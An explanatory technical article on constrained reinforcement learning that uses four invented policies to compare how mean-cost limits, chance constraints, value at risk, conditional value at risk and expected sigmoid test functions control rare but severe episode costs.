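# Constraining rare harms in reinforcement learning: conditional value at risk and expected test functions of cost

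## Why is a limit on average cost not enough?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

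Some agents can do damage while they earn their reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the example of robots that work among people and should never injure them while learning. It proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for such problems. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* illustrates the idea with a self-driving car that earns reward for getting from one place to another quickly. A separate cost function covers traffic safety, and the agent has to keep that cost within a limit.

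The usual limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so an agent can respect it and still occasionally cause severe harm. Researchers have therefore tried limiting other features of the cost, including conditional value at risk (the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes) and the expected value of a nonlinear function of cost, such as an S-shaped curve.

### The constrained Markov decision process

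Suppose the environment issues a nonnegative cost $c_t$ at every step $t$. The episode cost is the total,

$$C = \sum_t c_t ,$$

and it varies from one episode to the next, because the starting state, the agent's choices and the response of the environment all vary. The cost budget $d$ is the episode cost that the designer treats as the limit of the acceptable. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, work with simulated robots whose episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and set $d = 25$. In their locomotion tasks a step costs 1 if the robot moves faster than a set speed and 0 otherwise, so the budget amounts to 25 steps of speeding per episode. (Many algorithms shrink later costs by a discount factor during training. Tetteh and Fleming compare the plain total with the budget.)

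A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem of this kind together with a limit on cost. In its standard form, which goes back to the work of Eitan Altman in the 1990s, the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d ,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the return and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The condition on the right is the mean constraint.

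Limits on average cost are popular for a good mathematical reason. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so a weighted sum of the two is still an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) adds that expected cost is linear in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. If the designer knows how the environment behaves, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve.

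In practice most agents learn under the mean constraint through a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that sets the price of cost. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

while a second rule adjusts the price. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write that rule in its simplest form. With the usual floor at zero it reads

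$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 25$, a policy whose mean cost is 40 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15 per update, and a policy whose mean cost is 10 lowers it by 0.15 until it reaches zero. Apart from the floor, the multiplier is a running sum of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare this to integral control in engineering, and trace to it the overshoot and oscillation of cost that they observed during training. Their remedy, like that of Zhang and colleagues, makes the multiplier respond faster and more smoothly. The quantity it responds to is still the mean.

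### Four policies that satisfy the mean constraint

Four invented policies make the difficulty concrete. The budget is 25 for all of them.

| Policy | Episode cost | Mean cost | Share of episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 in every episode | 20 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 in 90%, 100 in 10% | 10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 in 99%, 1,000 in 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
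| 4 | 0 in 90%, 26 in 10% | 2.6 | 0.10 | 26 |

Tetteh and Fleming use Policy 2 as their example. All four policies satisfy the mean constraint, but Policy 1 comes closest to violating it, even though it is the only one that never goes over budget.

The multiplier $\lambda$ changes by the same amount under Policy 2 and Policy 3. Both have a mean cost of 10, so the violation term is $10 - 25 = -15$ for each, which lowers $\lambda$ equally. Tetteh and Fleming make the general point that policies with equal mean costs produce equal violations, whatever their cost distributions. Longer training doesn't help. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) states that the multiplier settles only when the mean cost is at most $d$, and that $\lambda$ can then be above zero only if the mean cost equals $d$ exactly. All four policies lie strictly below the budget, so if training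 settles on any of them, it settles with $\lambda = 0$. The agent then maximises return with no penalty for cost, even for the episodes under Policy 3 that have a cost of 1,000.

Real updates are noisier than this because the true mean is unknown and has to be estimated. The standard version of PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm of this type, uses the average cost over a batch of completed episodes, as *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the multiplier after every episode, using that episode's cost as the estimate. Under such a rule (leaving aside its scaling constant and upper cap), one episode of Policy 3 that costs 1,000 raises $\lambda$ by 975 step sizes. Each zero-cost episode then lowers it by 25, so 39 of them in a row cancel the rise, and Policy 3 produces 99 on average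 between catastrophes. The agent becomes cautious for a while after a catastrophe, and then $\lambda$ returns to zero.

The mean constraint does have some hold on extreme episodes. For any nonnegative cost, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{c} \le \frac{d}{c},$$

so with a budget of 25 at most 2.5% of episodes can cost 1,000 or more, and at most a quarter can cost 100 or more. That is a weak guarantee. A policy could have Policy 3's catastrophes two and a half times as often and still pass. *SteinGate* (2026) describes the mechanism as a balancing of rare catastrophic failures against a large number of safe runs, and *BCPPO* (2026) likewise warns that control of the mean can miss rare, costly outcomes.

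Readers can easily mistake a published guarantee about expected cost for one about the cost of a single episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, "with high probability", every policy its algorithm selects has an expected cost of at most $d$. The paper explains that this probability refers to randomness in the learning process. The theorem does not guarantee that an episode will probably cost at most $d$.

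### Exceedance probability and value at risk

An obvious repair is to limit how often episodes go over budget. The exceedance probability $P(C > c)$ is the probability that the episode cost is greater than a stated level $c$. A chance constraint requires

$$P(C > d) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The same requirement has a second form, which comes from finance. Value at risk (VaR) at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the smallest cost level that episodes exceed with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

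$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min\{x : P(C > x) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The chance constraint holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C) \le d$. Suppose that $P(C > d) \le \varepsilon$. Then $d$ is one of the levels in the definition of VaR, and since VaR is the smallest such level, it is at most $d$. Conversely, suppose that VaR is at most $d$. Then every episode whose cost exceeds $d$ also has a cost above VaR, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

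*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method on this equivalence, because the researchers found the probability itself too hard to turn into a training objective. They call the same number the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile. Their motivating example is a car with two routes to its goal, the first with a lower average cost but a longer tail. If a cost above 10 represents a catastrophe, the first route is more dangerous, but a limit on the mean favours it.

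At a tolerance of 0.05, the four policies have values at risk of 20, 100, 0 and 26, so Policies 1 and 3 pass and Policies 2 and 4 fail. Rejecting Policy 2 is the improvement the chance constraint was meant to bring. But the constraint also rejects Policy 4 for going one unit over budget in a tenth of its episodes, and it accepts Policy 3 because its catastrophes are rarer than the tolerance. Policy 3's value at risk is zero, which is better than that of the harmless Policy 1, and it would still be zero if each catastrophe cost a million.

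The choice of tolerance matters a lot when costs take only a few values, as they do here. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, all four policies pass, and Policy 2 has a value at risk of 0. At any tolerance slightly below 0.10, Policy 2's value at risk is 100. Only a tolerance below 0.01 excludes Policy 3.

The strictest option is to require that $C \le d$ with probability one, which only Policy 1 satisfies. Wachi and colleagues include this almost-sure constraint in their survey and note that stricter constraints of this kind usually mean less reward. Where some small risk is unavoidable, there may be no useful policy that satisfies the requirement.

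Chance constraints also lack the convenience that made the mean constraint popular. Suppose an episode has two risky steps, each of which costs 15 with probability 0.1. The expected cost is 3, however the two steps are related. If the two costs always occur together, one episode in ten costs 30 and exceeds a budget of 25, but if they never occur together, no episode exceeds it. The expected number of costly steps is the same in both cases, so a method that tracks only such averages cannot compute the probability of exceeding the budget. Lu and Yi show more generally that a chance constraint depends on the distribution of whole trajectories, and that the set of policies satisfying it is generally nonconvex, which makes the best of them harder to find.

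Checking a finished policy is simpler. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs many simulated trajectories, sorts them by the constrained quantity and tests whether the value at the required quantile is within the limit. The accuracy of this test depends on the quality of the simulator and the number of samples.

### How often, and how bad

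The chance constraint does not rule out Policy 3 because the exceedance probability measures only how often episodes go over budget, not how severe the harm is when they do. The last column of the table measures severity by the average cost of the episodes that go over budget.

The mean trades frequency against severity at a fixed rate. Policies 2, 3 and 4 have zero cost outside their bad episodes, so the mean cost of each is frequency times severity, which is $0.10 \times 100 = 10$ for Policy 2 and $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ for Policy 3. If a harm becomes ten times rarer and ten times worse, the mean doesn't change. That may be sensible for small, repeatable losses. Wear on a robot's joints adds up in roughly this way, and an owner who pays for repairs out of a yearly budget has little reason to care how the wear is spread over episodes. The same tradeoff is much harder to defend for injuries.

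Whether the frequency or the size of bad losses matters more depends on the application. Jung and colleagues contrast an insurance company with a maker of self-driving cars. The insurer needs to know how large the bad losses are to set a premium, so conditional value at risk suits it. The car maker, they argue, wants to guarantee a probability of accident, so the quantile is the right quantity. Their argument for the quantile depends on the assumption that going over the threshold means an accident and that accidents are similarly severe. If the cost also distinguishes a scraped bumper from a death, a guarantee about frequency leaves out most of what the public would want to know.

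### What the cost signal has to record

Whoever designs the cost signal decides whether it reflects such a distinction. The mean, the exceedance probability, value at risk and their alternatives are all computed from the distribution of $C$, so none of them can distinguish between two episodes with the same $C$. No limit on these measures, however strict, can constrain a harm that adds nothing to $C$.

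In the benchmark navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, the cost at each step is the number of safety rules the robot is breaking at that moment. A graze and a full-speed collision that last equally long therefore receive the same cost. A high episode cost means many violations or long ones, regardless of how hard the robot hit anything, so a constraint on the worst episodes would apply to those with the most or longest violations.

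A well-chosen signal, on the other hand, can make even the mean constraint do the work of a chance constraint. Let the cost be 1 at every step the agent spends in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so that $C$ counts unsafe steps. An episode with any unsafe step has a count of at least 1, and hence, as Wachi and colleagues show,

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[C].$$

Keeping the expected count below 0.01 thus guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred enters an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and aerial robots, uses the same idea but builds the tolerance $\delta$ into the cost. Over an episode of $T+1$ steps, an unsafe step has cost $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and a safe step has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If its mean is at most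 zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of entering an unsafe state.

The constraint behind this guarantee is stricter than intended when unsafe episodes are long. If an agent that enters an unsafe state typically stays there for 100 steps, an expected count of 0.01 allows only one such episode in 10,000, when the designer meant to allow one in 100. The guarantee is also useful only when the budget is well below one. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, the inequality shows only that a probability is at most 25, which is true of every probability.

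## What does a limit on conditional value at risk control?

Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes into account how much the bad episodes cost. For a chosen tail fraction $\alpha$, the share of worst episodes to be averaged, the constraint requires

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 25$, the worst tenth of episodes must have an average cost of at most 25. The measure comes from finance, where it is applied to portfolio losses instead of episode costs. It is also called expected shortfall there, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the two are the same quantity.

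### Averaging the upper quantiles

Imagine all the episodes a policy could produce, lined up from the most costly to the least, each taking up space in proportion to its probability. The cost at position $u$ along the line is the value at risk at tolerance $u$. CVaR is the average cost over the first stretch of length $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du .$$

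Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average cost of the episodes that cost at least $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$. The two definitions agree when the cost varies continuously. They can disagree when a positive share of episodes costs exactly $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, which is common in reinforcement learning, since the cost is often a count of steps and many episodes may have a count of zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, deal with this case by splitting the block of tied episodes and taking only as much of it as the tail has room for. Writing $v$ for $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$,

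$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C > v\}\bigr] + v\,\bigl(\alpha - P(C > v)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C > v\}$ is 1 if the cost is above $v$ and 0 otherwise. The first term collects the cost of the episodes worse than $v$. The second fills the rest of the tail with episodes that cost exactly $v$.

Policy 3 (cost 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0) shows how much the correction matters. At $\alpha = 0.1$ its value at risk is 0. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 1% that cost 1,000 and another 9% that cost 0, so CVaR is $(0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 0.09 \times 0)/0.1 = 100$. Averaging only the episodes strictly above the value at risk gives 1,000. Averaging those at or above it gives 10, which is the mean over all episodes, because every episode costs at least 0. A programmer who codes the simple definition can therefore limit the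 mean without noticing.

Sorting the episodes by cost avoids the problem. Given $n$ recorded episodes, one averages the costs of the $\alpha n$ most costly, with $\alpha n$ rounded down to a whole number. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this average converges to CVaR as $n$ grows, even when the matching estimate of value at risk, which is the lowest cost included in the average, does not converge. Policy 2 (cost 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0) is an example at $\alpha = 0.1$. The lowest cost in the worst tenth of the sample is 100 if enough episodes cost 100 to fill that tenth, and 0 otherwise. Both outcomes keep occurring however large the sample grows, but the average of the worst tenth still approaches 100.

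### The minimisation formula

The definition is awkward to optimise, because the tail has to be located before anyone can average over it, and it moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\nu)^+\bigr]\right\}.$$

Here $\nu$ is a trial threshold, and the hinge $(C-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $\nu$, or zero if it does not. Raising $\nu$ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about $P(C > \nu)/\alpha$ from the second. The expression therefore falls while more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have costs above $\nu$ and rises once fewer than that do, so it is smallest when $\nu$ equals the value at risk. If an interval of thresholds achieves the minimum, the value at risk is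 its left end.

For Policy 2, any $\nu$ between 0 and 100 gives an expected excess of $0.1 \times (100 - \nu)$. The expression in braces then has these values:

| Trial threshold ν | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The minimum is 50 at $\alpha = 0.2$, reached at $\nu = 0$, and 100 at $\alpha = 0.05$, reached at $\nu = 100$. In the middle column, the changes in the two terms cancel as $\nu$ varies, so every threshold from 0 to 100 gives 100. Policy 2's value at risk jumps from 100 to 0 at this tolerance, but its CVaR doesn't jump. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is always continuous in $\alpha$.

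Since CVaR is the minimum, every trial threshold gives an upper bound on it, and a single good threshold is enough to show that a policy complies. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use this to turn the CVaR constraint into a joint search for a policy and a threshold. With the terms rearranged, the constraint holds exactly when some $\nu$ satisfies

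$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\nu)^+\bigr] \le \alpha\,(d-\nu).$$

For a fixed $\nu$, this limits the expected value of a hinge function of cost. A CVaR constraint is therefore a hinge constraint in which $\nu$, the point where the hinge bends, can be chosen freely.

### The four policies again

Applied to the four policies of the previous section, the definition gives:

| Policy | α = 1 (the mean) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
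|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: always 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2: 100 in 10% | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 3: 1,000 in 1% | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4: 26 in 10% | 2.6 | 5.2 | 26 | 26 |

Only Policy 1 meets a limit of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ or at $\alpha = 0.01$. Policy 4 fails, as it did under the chance constraint, but it exceeds the limit by one unit, while Policies 2 and 3 exceed it by at least 75. A training rule that responds to the size of the violation would penalize Policies 2 and 3 much more than Policy 4.

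Policies 2 and 3 have the same CVaR, $10/\alpha$, at every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth of Policy 2's episodes all cost 100. In the worst tenth of Policy 3's episodes, one in ten costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the average is also 100. CVaR ignores the episodes outside the tail and averages the costs inside it, so within the tail it trades frequency against severity at a fixed rate, as the mean does over all episodes. The two policies' CVaRs differ only when $\alpha$ is below 0.1. Policy 2's stays at 100, while Policy 3's rises as $\alpha$ falls, reaching 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

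The choice of $\alpha$ should therefore start from the probability of the event that worries the designer. An event rarer than $\alpha$ shares the tail with milder episodes, which dilute it. The dilution has a limit, though. If costs are nonnegative and CVaR is at most $d$, then for any level $c$ above $d$

$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{\alpha d}{c},$$

because a share $p$ of episodes at or above $c$ contributes at least $pc/\alpha$ to CVaR. (The share $p$ has to be smaller than $\alpha$, or the whole tail would cost at least $c$.) This is the mean constraint's bound multiplied by $\alpha$. With a budget of 25, it cuts the share of episodes that may cost 1,000 from one in 40 to one in 400 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and to one in 4,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

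Keeping $\alpha = 0.1$ and cutting the limit to 2.5 would also give the last figure, but it would restrict ordinary costs as well. Policy 1, for example, meets a limit of 25 at $\alpha = 0.01$, but its conditional value at risk is far above 2.5 at any $\alpha$. Shrinking $\alpha$ instead tightens the constraint on rare episodes, but leaves fewer recorded episodes in the tail to average.

CVaR is never below value at risk or the mean, so a policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the mean constraint and the chance constraint with tolerance $\alpha$. How much stricter it is than the chance constraint depends on the shape of the tail. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions With Application to Portfolio*, derive formulas for several standard distributions. If costs follow an exponential distribution, whose tail thins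 out quickly, CVaR is value at risk plus the mean. With a mean of 10 and $\alpha = 0.1$ that is about 23 plus 10, so the policy passes the chance constraint at 25 and fails the CVaR constraint. For a Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out slowly, CVaR is value at risk times $a/(a-1)$, where a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. The factor is 2 for $a = 2$ and 11 for $a = 1.1$, and for $a \le 1$ CVaR is infinite. (Episodes with a step limit and a bounded cost per step cannot produce the infinite case.)

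These figures are comparable with published ones only if $\alpha$ means the same thing in both. Some papers use $\alpha$ for the share of episodes in the tail, as here, about as many use it for the share left out, and some use it both ways. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, first define CVaR as the expected value of the worst $\alpha$ of cost returns and then approximate it by averaging the quantiles from $\alpha$ up to 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the first formula averages the worst 10% of episodes, which would give 100 for Policy 2, and the second averages the worst 90%, which would give about 11.

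### Coherence

Much of CVaR's standing rests on four axioms that Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed in the 1990s for a reasonable measure of financial risk. A risk functional, meaning any rule $\rho$ that turns a cost distribution into one number, is coherent if it satisfies all of them. For costs $X$ and $Y$ they read:

- Monotonicity: if $X$ is never greater than $Y$, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$.
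- Translation: adding a certain cost $a$ adds $a$ to the risk, $\rho(X + a) = \rho(X) + a$.
- Scaling: for $k > 0$, $\rho(kX) = k\,\rho(X)$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$.

Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR satisfies all four properties for every distribution with a finite mean, provided the definition splits ties correctly. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that the two shortcuts that gave 10 and 1,000 for Policy 3 are not coherent in general.

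Value at risk violates the last axiom. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each of which costs 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. At a tolerance of 0.05, each hazard has a value at risk of 0. But at least one of them strikes in $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$ of episodes, so the value at risk of the total cost is 100, which exceeds the sum of the separate values. CVaR at the same level is $0.04 \times 100/0.05 = 80$ for each hazard and about 103 for the total, which is below the sum of 160. Value at risk can also fail this way when costs are continuous. In a solo paper, Tasche gives an example with two independent, continuously distributed Pareto losses, each with a value at risk of 98 at the 1% tolerance, where the sum has a value at risk of about 203.

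Because CVaR is subadditive, designers can safely divide a CVaR limit among teams. If one team keeps the CVaR of collision costs at 15 and another keeps the CVaR of speeding costs at 10, both at the same $\alpha$ and under the same final policy, the CVaR of the total cost is at most 25. Value at risk does not guarantee this. It is debatable whether measures of harm to people should satisfy axioms written for money.

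Subadditivity and scaling together make CVaR a convex function of the cost. The finance literature uses this property heavily because it lets portfolio managers minimise CVaR by linear programming. Reinforcement learning mostly doesn't inherit this advantage. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume that the decision does not affect the probabilities of the random events, and they call this independence essential for their key convexity results. The assumption is reasonable for an investor, whose purchases barely change the market, but not for an agent whose policy affects which states it meets and how often.

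Choosing at random between two policies that each satisfy a CVaR limit can violate that limit. Suppose Policy A has a cost of 25 in every episode, while Policy B has a cost of 100 in 2.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. At $\alpha = 0.1$ both have a CVaR of exactly 25, so both satisfy a limit of 25. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to decide which policy to follow, the worst 10% of episodes is made up of the 1.25% with a cost of 100 and another 8.75% with a cost of 25. Their average cost is about 34, which exceeds the limit. This cannot happen under a limit on mean cost, because the mean of the mixture lies between the means of the two policies.

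### The dual form

CVaR has a second formula that looks quite unlike the first. Let the weight $\xi$ multiply the probability of each outcome. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, start from the known identity

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1 .$$

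CVaR is the highest mean cost that an adversary can produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor $\xi$, which can differ between outcomes but cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. The condition $\mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$ ensures that the new probabilities add up to one.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can multiply probabilities by at most 10. It can raise the probability of Policy 2's bad episode from 0.1 to 1 and that of Policy 3's catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.1, so the worst mean cost is 100 under both policies. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the adversary could multiply by 100 and make Policy 3's catastrophe certain.

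Chow and colleagues extend this to a sequence of steps. The adversary can now change each transition probability between states, but the product of its multipliers along any trajectory must not exceed $1/\alpha$. They prove that the worst expected cost under this limit equals the CVaR of the cost under the original model. Suppose an accident requires a sensor to fail and then a brake to fail. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can make one failure ten times as likely, or each about three times as likely, but not both ten times as likely. Older robust methods allow the worst case at every step, which Chow and colleagues consider very conservative.

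A CVaR limit can also protect against errors in the simulator used to train an agent, whatever the designer's attitude to risk. If the policy has a CVaR of at most 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ in simulation, its mean cost in reality is also at most 25, provided that no trajectory is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulator. This guarantee covers only the mean cost in reality, so it protects less against rare bad episodes than the same limit would if the simulator were accurate. It also doesn't cover events that are impossible in the simulator. If the simulator gives brake failure zero probability, no choice of $\alpha$ covers it, because any multiple of zero is zero.

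### Relatives of CVaR

CVaR gives equal weight to every episode in the tail and none to the others. Spectral risk measures relax this. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, write them as

$$\rho_\sigma(C) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du ,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at position $u$ when episodes run from the cheapest to the most costly. The weight $\sigma(u)$ is nonnegative, never decreases with $u$ and has a total of 1. CVaR is the case where $\sigma$ is 0 up to $1 - \alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ beyond. Kim and colleagues also list a smoother weight, which at the level corresponding to $\alpha = 0.1$ is $10u^9$. It gives Policy 2 a risk of about 65 and Policy 3 a risk of about 96, so it separates the two where CVaR cannot. It also gives Policy 4 a risk of about 17, which is inside a budget of 25. Any such weight can be approximated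 by a staircase, and a staircase weight amounts to a weighted average of CVaRs at several tail fractions (with the plain mean as the case $\alpha = 1$). A designer unsure whether to watch the worst 10% or the worst 1% can in this way watch both.

Entropic value at risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced, weights costs exponentially:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf_{t > 0}\; \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tC}]}{\alpha} .$$

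Entropic value at risk is also coherent and has a dual form. Its adversary must keep the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken under the new probabilities, to at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$, instead of obeying a separate cap on each multiplier. Every reweighting that CVaR allows meets this condition, so entropic value at risk is never smaller than CVaR at the same $\alpha$. The adversary can also put more probability on the very worst outcomes than CVaR allows. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it can raise the probability of the catastrophe from 1% to 64%, so Policy 3 scores about 641, while Policy 2 still scores 100. However, the exponential average is infinite for heavy-tailed costs such as the Pareto, even where CVaR is finite.

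Optimized certainty equivalents, a family due to Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle, keep the shape of the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula and replace the hinge by a general penalty:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_\ell(C) = \inf_{\nu}\; \bigl\{\nu + \mathbb{E}[\ell(C - \nu)]\bigr\},$$

where $\ell$ is convex and nondecreasing, passes through zero at zero, and has 1 among its slopes there. The penalty $\ell(x) = x^+/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $\ell(x) = x$ gives the mean. With $\ell(x) = (e^{tx} - 1)/t$ the result is $\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{tC}]$, known as the entropic risk. Members of the family satisfy monotonicity and translation but not always scaling. Entropic risk is an example: doubling every cost can more than double it.

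The buffered probability of exceedance turns CVaR round. CVaR takes a tail fraction and returns a cost, while the buffered probability takes a cost level and returns the tail fraction whose average equals that level. Norton and colleagues give the formula

$$\bar p_d(C) = \min_{\gamma < d}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - \gamma)^+\bigr]}{d - \gamma} .$$

The ratio $(C-\gamma)^+/(d-\gamma)$ is at least 1 whenever the cost reaches $d$, so the buffered probability is never below the ordinary exceedance probability. For exponential costs, the buffered probability is $e \approx 2.7$ times as large when $d$ is at least the mean. With a mean of 10, about 8% of episodes cost more than 25, and the buffered probability is about 22%. At a budget of 25, the four policies have buffered probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.104, compared with ordinary exceedance probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. Requiring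 the buffered probability to be at most $\alpha$ is equivalent to requiring CVaR to be at most $d$, so Policies 2 and 3 tie here as well. The buffered form is convenient for a designer who can name an unacceptable average cost for the worst episodes but has no natural value for $\alpha$. Policy 4, at 0.104, failed narrowly and would have passed if the designer had set $\alpha$ at 0.11.

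## What does a limit on the expected sigmoid of cost control?

A CVaR limit restricts the expected value of a hinge function of cost, and the point where the hinge bends is free to move. A designer can also pick one function before training and keep it. If the test function $h$ is any nondecreasing function of the episode cost, the expected-test-function constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(C)] \le \varepsilon ,$$

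where the risk budget $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable average of $h$. This is the mean constraint with $h(C)$ in place of $C$, so what it controls depends entirely on the shape of $h$. *SteinGate* states the constraint in this general form for reinforcement learning, and names soft thresholds, exponential and power penalties, and survival functions as candidates for $h$.

A sigmoid is a soft threshold. For a budget of 25, one example is

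$$h(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-25)/5}} .$$

The sigmoid is about 0.007 at a cost of 0, exactly 0.5 at the budget, and above 0.99 for costs above about 48. The 5 in the exponent is the width, which sets how gradually the sigmoid rises.

### Weights on the cost axis

The effect of any test function becomes clearer when one splits it into small steps. For a nonnegative cost, $h(C)$ is $h(0)$ plus everything $h$ gains between 0 and $C$:

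$$h(C) = h(0) + \int_0^C h'(c)\,dc = h(0) + \int_0^\infty h'(c)\,\mathbf{1}\{C > c\}\,dc .$$

The average of $\mathbf{1}\{C > c\}$ over episodes is the exceedance probability $P(C > c)$. Averaging both sides therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h(C)] = h(0) + \int_0^\infty h'(c)\,P(C > c)\,dc .$$

An expected test function equals the constant $h(0)$ plus a weighted sum of the probabilities that the cost exceeds each level, where each level's weight is the slope of $h$ at that level.

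| Shape | $h(c)$ | Weight on $P(C > c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $c$ | 1 at every level |
| Indicator | 1 if $c > d$, otherwise 0 | all of it at $d$ |
| Sigmoid of width $w$ | $1/(1 + e^{-(c-d)/w})$ | highest at $d$, small far from it |
| Hinge | $(c - \nu)^+$ | 0 below $\nu$, 1 above |
| Exponential | $e^{tc}$ with $t > 0$ | $t e^{tc}$, growing without limit |

The straight line gives the mean constraint. The indicator jumps at $d$ and has no slope there, but its expectation is $P(C > d)$, so it gives the chance constraint. Value at risk expresses the same requirement, and *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it is particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state. With the exponential, very costly episodes dominate. At $t = 0.1$, the level 100 has about 1,800 times the weight of the level 25.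 The sigmoid of width 5 puts half its weight on costs between about 19.5 and 30.5, and nine tenths on costs between about 10 and 40.

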